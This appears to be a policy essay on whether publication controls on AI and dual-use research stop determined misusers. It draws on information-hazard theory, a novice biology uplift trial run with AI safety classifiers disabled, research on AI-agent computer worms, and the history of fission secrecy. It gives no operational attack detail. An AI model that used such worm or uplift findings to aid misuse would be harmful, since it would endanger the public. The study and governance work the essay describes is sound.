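# Whether publication controls on AI research stop determined actors or only compliant ones

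## What publication controls are and whom they bind

Publication controls are rules and practices that prevent, delay or limit the release of research findings, details, code or models. Critics argue that these controls stop only people who would have done no harm, because anyone determined to misuse the research will ignore the rules or get the knowledge elsewhere. Defenders argue that the controls slow or stop many people who would do harm, because most would-be misusers depend on what others publish.

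Both sides accept that true information can be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom did not estimate how common such harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a finding hazardous does not settle whether anyone should withhold it.

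### What a publication contains

AI researchers can release some parts of their work and keep the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, listed insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and argued that each helps different readers.

The most basic component is the fact that something is possible. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Such a fact helps skilled readers most, if they were unsure whether the effort would be worthwhile. Drawing attention to a fact already in print can also help an adversary, who must search among countless ways to do harm. Public worry about one of them shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

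In November 2026, news of a discovery in cryptography spread before the details that made it less alarming. The AI company Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of methods that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Before any method was public, a single unexplained link set off fears that AI had broken the encryption behind banks and messaging apps, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (2026). After the papers came out, independent researchers who had reviewed the main result told NPR, for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack was completely impractical because it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The details may become less reassuring, since a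 group of cryptographers who assessed the work expects others to improve the attack soon.

A method or scientific insight matters most to skilled readers who could not quite have worked it out alone. Exact details, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen or the settings of a training run, save a reader who already knows the method much trial and error. Code helps less skilled readers more than experts, who can rebuild it from the paper. A dataset helps someone who can train a model but cannot gather the data. Model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system, help people who cannot afford to train one, especially when the training took a lot of computing power.

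Authors can withhold some parts of a publication and release others, because different parts help different people. Publishing the method without the code makes misuse harder for unskilled people but makes little difference to experts. Shevlane and Dafoe note that this also denies the code to unskilled defenders, and that a paper often prompts further work that makes misuse easier again.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one such choice. A worm is a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, and the researchers acknowledge that malicious actors could use their methods to create malware. They told several Canadian government bodies about the threat, and those conversations shaped their publication choices and their prepublication review, in which someone else examines the work. They committed to releasing their test environment and documenting how they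 had contained the worm.

The last component is evaluation results, which record what a model can do. Regulators and defenders need them to judge a risk, but a would-be misuser can also use them to learn which model is worth obtaining, and a competitor may learn how the developer works.

### Authors, intermediaries and readers

A publication control can apply to the authors who might publish a work, the intermediaries who handle it, or the readers who receive it.

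Publication controls apply first to authors, who know of a finding before anyone else does and may withhold it by choice or because a law requires it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), asked who should weigh the risk: the research team, its institution, an independent board, a government or an international body. She thought the answer might depend on the type of harm. She also conceded that "all norms enjoy only limited compliance", and that an organisation might overstate a danger to justify keeping a commercial secret.

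*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a remedy for that second problem. A committee of at least three people would make each decision to withhold: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert. The researchers would then disclose that they had withheld something and give the basic reason. The proposal assumes that this disclosure would not defeat the restriction. But Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and work harder on it. The assumption seems sound where the danger lies in a sequence or a set of weights, but weak where a bare fact is itself dangerous.

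Intermediaries such as journals, conferences, hosting sites and employers can stop an author from releasing a work, as long as the author needs them. Some get this power from contracts. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought no approval rights over the full text of reports. Such clauses are a problem because the same fact about a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

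Controls on readers let the work exist but limit who gets it. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic showed drafts of its lattice papers to outside cryptographers and the US government before anyone else.

A rule can bind everyone it covers and still leave outsiders free to find and publish the same results. On the day the lattice papers appeared, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop putting cryptography questions to the company's models. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Even if every employee obeys, OpenAI has already released other models that anyone can download and run, as The Free Press Journal points out in *OpenAI Restricts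 AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. An outsider who finds a weakness with one of them is free to post it. Separate groups do sometimes find the same flaws. Two security firms, Calif and Wiz, each found the critical flaws in the programming language PHP that forced emergency patches in October 2026, and Calif used an OpenAI model. The reported rule may still gain time if OpenAI's internal models can find weaknesses that no outsider's model can, but staff compliance does not widen that gap.

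The controls themselves fall into six kinds:

- Voluntary withholding: researchers or their laboratory hold back all or part of a finding, as OpenAI did for a time in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.
- Classification: a government declares knowledge secret and forbids its holders to pass it on.
- Editorial review: a journal, conference or funder examines a work for hazards and can ask for changes or refuse it.
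- Licensing: a state requires a permit before controlled technology reaches foreigners, or a developer sets terms for the use of its model.
- Disclosure rules: a law or an agreed practice fixes who must hear of a flaw or a dangerous capability first, and when the public may.
- Bans: the law forbids the research itself, and often its publication too. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bar its parties from publishing or even teaching prohibited AI research.

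### Determination and capability

Determination and capability are different qualities, though people who say that controls cannot stop "determined actors" often treat them as one. Determination is the will to keep trying to publish, obtain or use a finding despite the rule and the consequences of breaking it. Capability is the skill, equipment and money needed to produce a finding or to turn a published one into something that works. An actor can have much of one and little of the other. It also matters whether controlling that actor is meant to keep a finding from becoming public or to keep it from people who would misuse it.

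| Actor | Determination | Capability | Matters mainly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| State programme | High | High | Reader; it rarely publishes |
| Funded criminal group | High while the profit lasts | Middling; it can hire skill | Reader |
| Lone amateur | Anything from idle to obsessive | Low | Reader |
| Rogue academic | High | High in skill, low in money and computing power | Author |
| Law-abiding laboratory | Low once a rule applies | Very high | Author |

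These placings are rough and won't fit every case. Several follow *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, planned for covert state projects with excellent security, established laboratories that are highly competent and generally obey the law, and rogue academics who may act from ideology and would probably make slow progress.

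The rogue academic's capability depends on the scale of the experiment. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. A skilled person with modest funds could therefore produce some findings unnoticed. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips, which are harder to hide.

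State programmes rank highest on both scales, and the case against controls usually rests on them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists what they can do when a developer withholds a model: steal it, copy from a hosted version, buy access through intermediaries, or use a comparable model from abroad. Well-funded criminal groups can do some of this too, but amateurs usually cannot. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that states are probably the hardest actors to affect, but they object to treating states as the only wrongdoers, because publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not discover it themselves. They add that many actors can rebuild code from a paper, while few outside the research community could have had the paper's original insight. So even for states, the claim that they would "get it anyway" may hold for the code but not for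 the idea behind it.

Defenders vary in capability as well. Commey argues that those with few resources often lack other ways to get a withheld model, so a restriction can delay them longer than the well-equipped adversaries it is aimed at. He does not conclude that developers should release everything, because casual misusers have even fewer substitutes than these defenders, and open release would give them nearly the full benefit.

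### Deterrence and denial

Deterrence makes someone unwilling to act, usually by making the consequences worse for him, while denial makes him unable to act, however determined he is. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) similarly distinguishes measures that limit what people can do with AI from sanctions that follow misuse. Its examples of limiting measures include researchers choosing not to publish, conferences reviewing papers for possible harms and, in extreme cases, secrecy orders on patents.

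Penalties deter only people who care about them and whom the authorities can identify and reach. Scher guesses informally that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the total effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because people would fear prison and stigma and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. A high share of the people who continued would be those whom penalties do not deter, such as the staff of a covert project protected by its own government.

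Denying access to a model's weights can stop misusers without anyone having to identify them, because even an obsessed amateur cannot run weights he cannot get. It does not stop anyone who has another source, and it also restricts honest users. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and would reserve them for cases where other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available.

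Most publication controls combine deterrence and denial but apply them to different people. A penalty deters the author from publishing, and the author's silence denies the finding to the reader. The critics' slogan is therefore wrong as a general claim. A rule that only law-abiding authors obey can stop a determined misuser if those authors are the only people who have the finding and he cannot steal it from them. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a spectrum with that situation at one end, where all the relevant expertise lies in communities that would not misuse it. At the other end, the would-be attackers are among the world's best experts, so the controls deny them nothing even if everyone else obeys.

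A single researcher who publishes a withheld finding can make it available to everyone because, as Crootof observes, researchers can always release a finding later but can never call it back. If ninety-nine out of a hundred capable teams keep quiet, the finding stays private only until the hundredth reaches it and publishes. That may give defenders enough time to prepare, though critics can fairly say that it is only a delay.

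## Which would-be misusers a withheld finding can stop

The claim that publication controls affect only the compliant assumes that determined actors will get the knowledge whether or not anyone publishes it, and that compliant actors would never have misused it. If both assumptions are true, a control hinders science and defenders without improving security.

Some AI researchers argued in 2019 that withholding a model would not stop malicious actors, after OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed some of these researchers. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published its code, reasoning that malicious actors could easily build their own. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to show that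 a malicious actor could do the same. People who work on terrorism have made the same argument. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) surveyed 186 American homeland security officials. One wrote that "terrorists/criminals will normally find the information regardless", while agencies short of resources would not search as hard.

The Brown students showed that skilled people using OpenAI's paper could rebuild the model. Most would-be propagandists are not graduate students in computer science, though, so this is weak evidence that they could do the same. The conclusion that withholding is futile assumes that anyone who wants a finding can get it.

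The premise about compliant actors is weaker than it seems, because people who mean no harm can still use a finding carelessly. Shevlane and Dafoe mention the Morris worm, which a graduate student meant to be harmless but which was far more virulent than he expected. More importantly, compliant people may publish what a misuser could not have found for himself. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether determined actors get the knowledge anyway, which varies by actor.

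### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for an attacker's having the knowledge even if this particular work is never published. The attacker might discover it independently, learn it from another attacker, read it in another group's publication, or steal it by breaking into the laboratory. One able attacker can also supply many others who would have found nothing alone, as a criminal does by selling his tools. A state that guards its methods doesn't share them this way, so other attackers may still lack a finding that the state already has.

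Publication also does not help attackers who cannot use the work. They have to come across it, understand it, and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing or may be a large investment and a body of other knowledge. If the work describes a defence, they have to adapt it for attack, for example by studying a detection system to learn how to avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the ability to do all this absorption and application capacity.

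A subtraction brings the two conditions together. For any one actor, the difference that publication makes is:

gain from publication = P(success if published) − P(success if withheld)

A published finding is of almost no use to an amateur who would fail even with it or to a state programme that would succeed without it. It is most useful to actors whose abilities fall between these two.

Which attackers gain from publication depends on how hard the finding is to discover and how hard it is to apply. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's most capable scientists could have made the discovery. No attacker would have found it alone, so even very capable attackers gain from publication. In the "script kiddie" case, named after unskilled hackers who run other people's programs, applying the finding takes hardly any skill, so even amateurs can use it.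 Ready-made code that exploits a software flaw is an example. If researchers released a brilliant discovery together with an easy tool for using it, nearly every attacker would gain.

Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, seems to have been the kind of would-be misuser a withheld finding can stop. He was determined and trained, but he reportedly worked out how to make another nerve agent, VX, only after he found the formula for a precursor in a chemistry magazine, according to a RAND Corporation study that Shapiro and Siegel cite. He might have found the formula elsewhere in time, and one reported case is weak evidence of how often publication makes the difference.

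### Skills that a paper does not carry

Published instructions are often not enough, because part of the work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that such knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They wrote that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

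Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, took up their work and described several programmes that struggled despite having the documents. The Soviet Union had plans from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American bomb project, but took four years to build the industry it needed, and its engineers had to reinvent processes the Americans had already worked out. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers could read everything that the first, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. They were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so missing know-how was not their only handicap. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have done little to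 speed up Pakistan's programme.

Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but probably doesn't stop it. That conclusion was based on states that had money and years of time. A group that lacked both might give up.

In the nuclear cases, even states with spies and blueprints had to spend years learning, which counts against the idea that a determined actor simply gets the knowledge. But if a blueprint did so little for Pakistan, keeping it secret would also have gained little. Withholding a document matters most when it supplies what the attacker lacks. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists at Livermore designed a bomb from public sources. The experiment tested design but not construction, where much of the tacit knowledge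 lies.

Tacit knowledge also becomes less of a barrier as a technique matures. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Code and trained models can similarly reduce the need for tacit knowledge in AI research.

The secretive cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. Its failure fits the argument that such work depends on tacit knowledge, but its history doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of skill, bad management or bad luck.

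*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody taught them the biology, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

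Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

The group without AI is at least as relevant to publication controls. Its members could search textbooks, public databases, scientific papers and instructional videos, but 71 of the 76 did not complete the sequence, so most of them lacked something other than access to published knowledge. The other five finished without a teacher within 39 half-day sessions, so the skill barrier is high but some novices can overcome it.

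The AI models may have helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the event and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly harmful) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Even so, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like.

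The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit from AI. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants got the laboratory and materials free and did some simplified tasks separately, so a real project would be harder. But a real misuser could take longer than eight weeks, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as a worst case.

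Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from roughly 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. If later models give novices more of that benefit in the laboratory, they will extend the Goldilocks zone to less skilled people, and withholding a hazardous detail will stop more people than it does now. But a model that can coach a novice may also be able to work out the detail, in which case withholding it would stop fewer people.

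### Counting every kind of misuser

An invented example shows what difference it makes to count all wrongdoers, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, and not only states. Suppose 5 state programmes, 50 organised groups and 5,000 individuals would all like to misuse a finding, with these chances of success:

| Actor | Number | Chance if published | Chance if withheld | Expected users if published | Expected users if withheld |
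|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes | 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Organised groups | 50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 15 | 5 |
| Individuals | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 5,055 | | | 29.75 | 14.5 |

Withholding the finding cuts the expected number of successful users by about half, from 29.75 to 14.5. Organised groups account for 10 of the 15.25 users it is expected to stop, and states for only 0.25, so the control would look useless to anyone who considered only states.

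If a state that succeeds does 100 units of harm, a group 1 unit and an individual 0.1, expected harm is 491 units with publication (475 + 15 + 1) and 455.5 without it (450 + 5 + 0.5). Withholding still stops half of the users but prevents only 7 per cent of the harm. Of the 35.5 units prevented, 25 come from the fall in states' chance of success from 0.95 to 0.90.

The critics' case is strongest if states do most of the damage, because the value of a control then depends mainly on a small change in what states can do, which nobody can measure well. If states would succeed 95 per cent of the time whether or not a finding is withheld, withholding it prevents only 10.5 units of harm, or 2 per cent of the total. If withholding it lowered their chance of success to 80 per cent, it would prevent 85.5 units, or 17 per cent.

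The weights are as uncertain as the probabilities, and they depend on the kind of finding. Running a national disinformation campaign takes a large organisation, so a state can do far more with a text generator than an individual can. But a pathogen that spreads by itself could let a small group do as much damage as a state. The weights would then be nearly equal, and withholding the finding would prevent close to half of the harm.

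### What defenders lose

The example so far leaves out defenders, who would use the finding for protection. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same tests to defenders as to attackers, asking whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders alone, they also ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a solution exists, and what it costs to put in place.

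Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch to users over the internet. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. There is hardly any defense against nuclear weapons, and the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against them.

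Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI research was more like research on locks than on software, because the weaknesses it helps people exploit are hard to fix. They described criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main examples, from 2019, involve deception. AI research on finding software flaws is different, because programmers can often fix the flaws it finds.

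Shapiro and Siegel reached a more favourable view of openness by modelling a government and a terrorist group as players in a game. In one version, both sides search for weak points that neither knows about yet. The government fixes those it finds, and the terrorists look for the best one to attack. Publishing general information speeds up both searches. The longer the terrorists search, the more weak points the government has already fixed, so eventually they do better to attack the best target they have found. If the government finds and fixes weak points much faster than the terrorists find them, publication helps the government on balance. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release is harmful.

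Another version deals with a weak point that the government already knows about. Publishing makes terrorists more likely to learn of the target, but it may also lead to better protection. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that terrorists already know about a target, and an attack on it would succeed half the time. The risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If publication ensures that they know, but better defences cut the success rate to 30 per cent, the risk falls to 0.30. If the chance that they already knew was only 10 per cent, publication would raise the risk from 0.05 to 0.30.

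Shapiro and Siegel advise secrecy when terrorists probably don't know of a weakness and publicity would do little to help defend it, and openness when terrorists probably already know and publicity would help a lot. They cite the American border fingerprint system, where two outside researchers used performance data from a government website to find a weakness that terrorists could exploit and work out a fix, which the government was adopting. The system's managers had never considered the problem, so they would not have known to ask for help.

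Ideally, the government would share such information only with defenders. Shapiro and Siegel doubt that this works for general information, because officials have to know which experts they need and what those experts need to see. It works better for a known weakness, because officials can tell the owner directly. Even then, a private owner may not spend enough on protection without public pressure. Power companies, for instance, took stockpiling spare parts for vulnerable substations seriously only after many articles had pointed out the danger.

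A survey of one training programme's alumni suggests that many officials had doubts about secrecy. Two thirds of respondents said that secrecy had increased since 2000, and 60 per cent thought that the changes in information control had done nothing for public safety or had harmed it. The response rate was 38 per cent, and these opinions do not measure what secrecy achieved.

The model also assumes that the government's side has far more analysts than the terrorists and that those analysts can act on what they learn. Shapiro and Siegel defend the first assumption for small underground groups, which usually have negligible research capabilities, but they note that al-Qaeda did basic research while it had a safe haven in Afghanistan. The assumption would be a poor one for a hostile state. The model also concerns government information about targets, whereas a scientific paper may describe a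 new way to attack all of them. Attackers' weakness at research is a reason to publish if defenders can fix the problem before those attackers exploit it, but a reason to withhold if no fix exists, because such attackers probably could not find the method themselves.

Defenders can also make publication the better choice in the invented population. Publication led to 491 units of harm there and withholding to 455.5, so publication would be better if it let defenders prevent more than about 7 per cent of the total harm. If the comparison counted misusers instead of harm, defenders would have to stop more than half of them. The defence would also have to work against states, because one that stopped every group and individual but no state would leave 475 units of harm, still more than withholding leaves.

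### How many authors have to stay silent

The figures for a withheld finding hold only if every team that has it stays silent. Let each of N teams have a probability p of publishing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 10 teams each independently have a 10 per cent chance of publishing a finding, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. A rule that halves each team's chance to 5 per cent lowers this to 40 per cent. With 50 teams, the same rule lowers it only from 99.5 to 92 per cent, so the same compliance from each team achieves much less when more teams could publish.

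In the invented population, perfect secrecy would reduce the expected number of users by 15.25. Under these probabilities, the rule reduces it by about 4 with 10 teams, from 24.4 to 20.6, and by about 1 with 50 teams.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this problem arises even when everyone wants what is best for the world. Each team estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and every estimate contains some error. The team with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. If publication would do net harm equal to the typical error in the estimates, each team has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With only four teams, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one publishes.

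Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example of a well-meaning researcher who misjudged what to share. He realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and colleagues say triggered the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his decision was a mistake. He was certainly not a rogue, and people like him weaken the premise that controls on well-meaning researchers achieve nothing, because a rule can stop an honest misjudgement that the person making it would never recognise.

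Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which each team becomes more reluctant to act alone. Teams can share their reasons and try to agree, although discussing a hazardous finding may spread it. A team can also ask what it would think if it knew it was the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a lone team should publish if it expects any net benefit. With two teams, each should publish only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations, and with four teams the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

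If any one of several reviewers can veto a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and too little gets published. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly to the principle that people should not act alone against a consensus, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support it. People who ignored the consensus have done a great deal of good, and always following the principle would have prevented some of it. This is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for the few findings where a mistake could kill many people and nobody could undo the release.

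The formula also treats the teams as independent, but real teams read each other's work, attend the same conferences and follow the same norms. If they all reached the same decision for the same reasons, 10 teams would behave like one and the chance of publication would be 10 per cent rather than 65. A norm of withholding that the whole field shares can therefore reduce the chance of publication by more than the halving example suggests.

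A researcher in a crowded field can reasonably say that her own restraint changes nothing. If 50 teams each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing a finding, her silence lowers the chance that it is published from 99.5 to 99.4 per cent. Shevlane and Dafoe think that she should set this aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The advice makes sense if her choice influences others or if someone can make a rule for everyone. Otherwise, she gives up a publication and the finding comes out anyway. To bring the chance of publication down to 40 per cent, a rule for all 50 teams would have to cut each team's chance to about 1 per cent.

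## Voluntary withholding and internal review by researchers

In 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade every laboratory outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission. They had no legal power to enforce this, and a single refusal made the attempt fail. A year later American physicists tried again and succeeded. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs both attempts from private letters, telegrams and interviews.

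The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had seen the danger before anyone else. In 1933 he began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and with the mechanisms he had in mind at the time, it was. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had taken out a patent to keep some control over the idea.

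In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

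### Joliot-Curie's refusal

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that it might be necessary to stop publishing. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

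Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper came out, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought the French would have to agree to withhold their results if the Americans kept doing so, since otherwise the French would be sharing their work without seeing the Americans' work in return.

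Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French on 31 March with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along.

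Joliot-Curie turned down the pact to withhold publication. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees loosely attached to Columbia University. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken press report had led them to think that the Washington group had already announced the key result. Szilard explained the mistake by cable, and Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

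Joliot-Curie suffered no penalty for refusing. The Americans, who had waited, stood to lose credit for their work, so Columbia gave up and let the *Physical Review* print its papers. As with the unilateralist's curse, one group decided for all of them. But Joliot-Curie was not reckless. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 to make one.

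On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in both Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The publication helped to start Germany's official programme even though the country had some of the world's best physicists, who would probably have measured the number themselves before long. But Columbia was the only other laboratory running a similar experiment at the time, so a pact not to publish might have gained some months.

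### Breit's review committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper concluding that a nuclear reactor could probably be made to work. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that withholding work was a greater sacrifice for physicists who had not yet made a name, and suggested a fund to compensate them. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he also drafted a letter for Albert Einstein in spring 1940 warning the White House that Szilard would publish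 details of a chain reaction unless promised research money arrived.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that predicted a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that a paper of his own was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. But on 15 June the journal published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not seen its connection to fission. Voluntary withholding fails in such cases even if every author is willing, because an author must first notice the hazard.

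Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got round this problem by asking journal editors to submit papers on fission, before printing them, to a new subcommittee on uranium that he chaired under the National Research Council. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes the procedure. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to the other members and told the editors what the subcommittee had decided. The subcommittee let harmless papers through. Breit expected the others to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

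The arrangement was voluntary, so an author who defied it would have broken no law, but he would have struggled to find an American journal to print his paper. The Smyth Report judged it very successful. Breit needed a few editors in one country to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory in several countries. The war also made people more willing to agree. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Before long, most American physicists had joined war work and had few papers to submit.

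Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that Fermi later said physicists, not generals or security officers, had started nuclear secrecy, and that he gave Szilard most of the credit. Congress replaced this voluntary silence with legal duties in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

### The unpublished graphite measurement

The best-known evidence that withholding affected a determined state concerns a measurement of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But he withheld it after George Pegram, the senior physicist who had ended the attempt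 at secrecy in 1939, made the same request.

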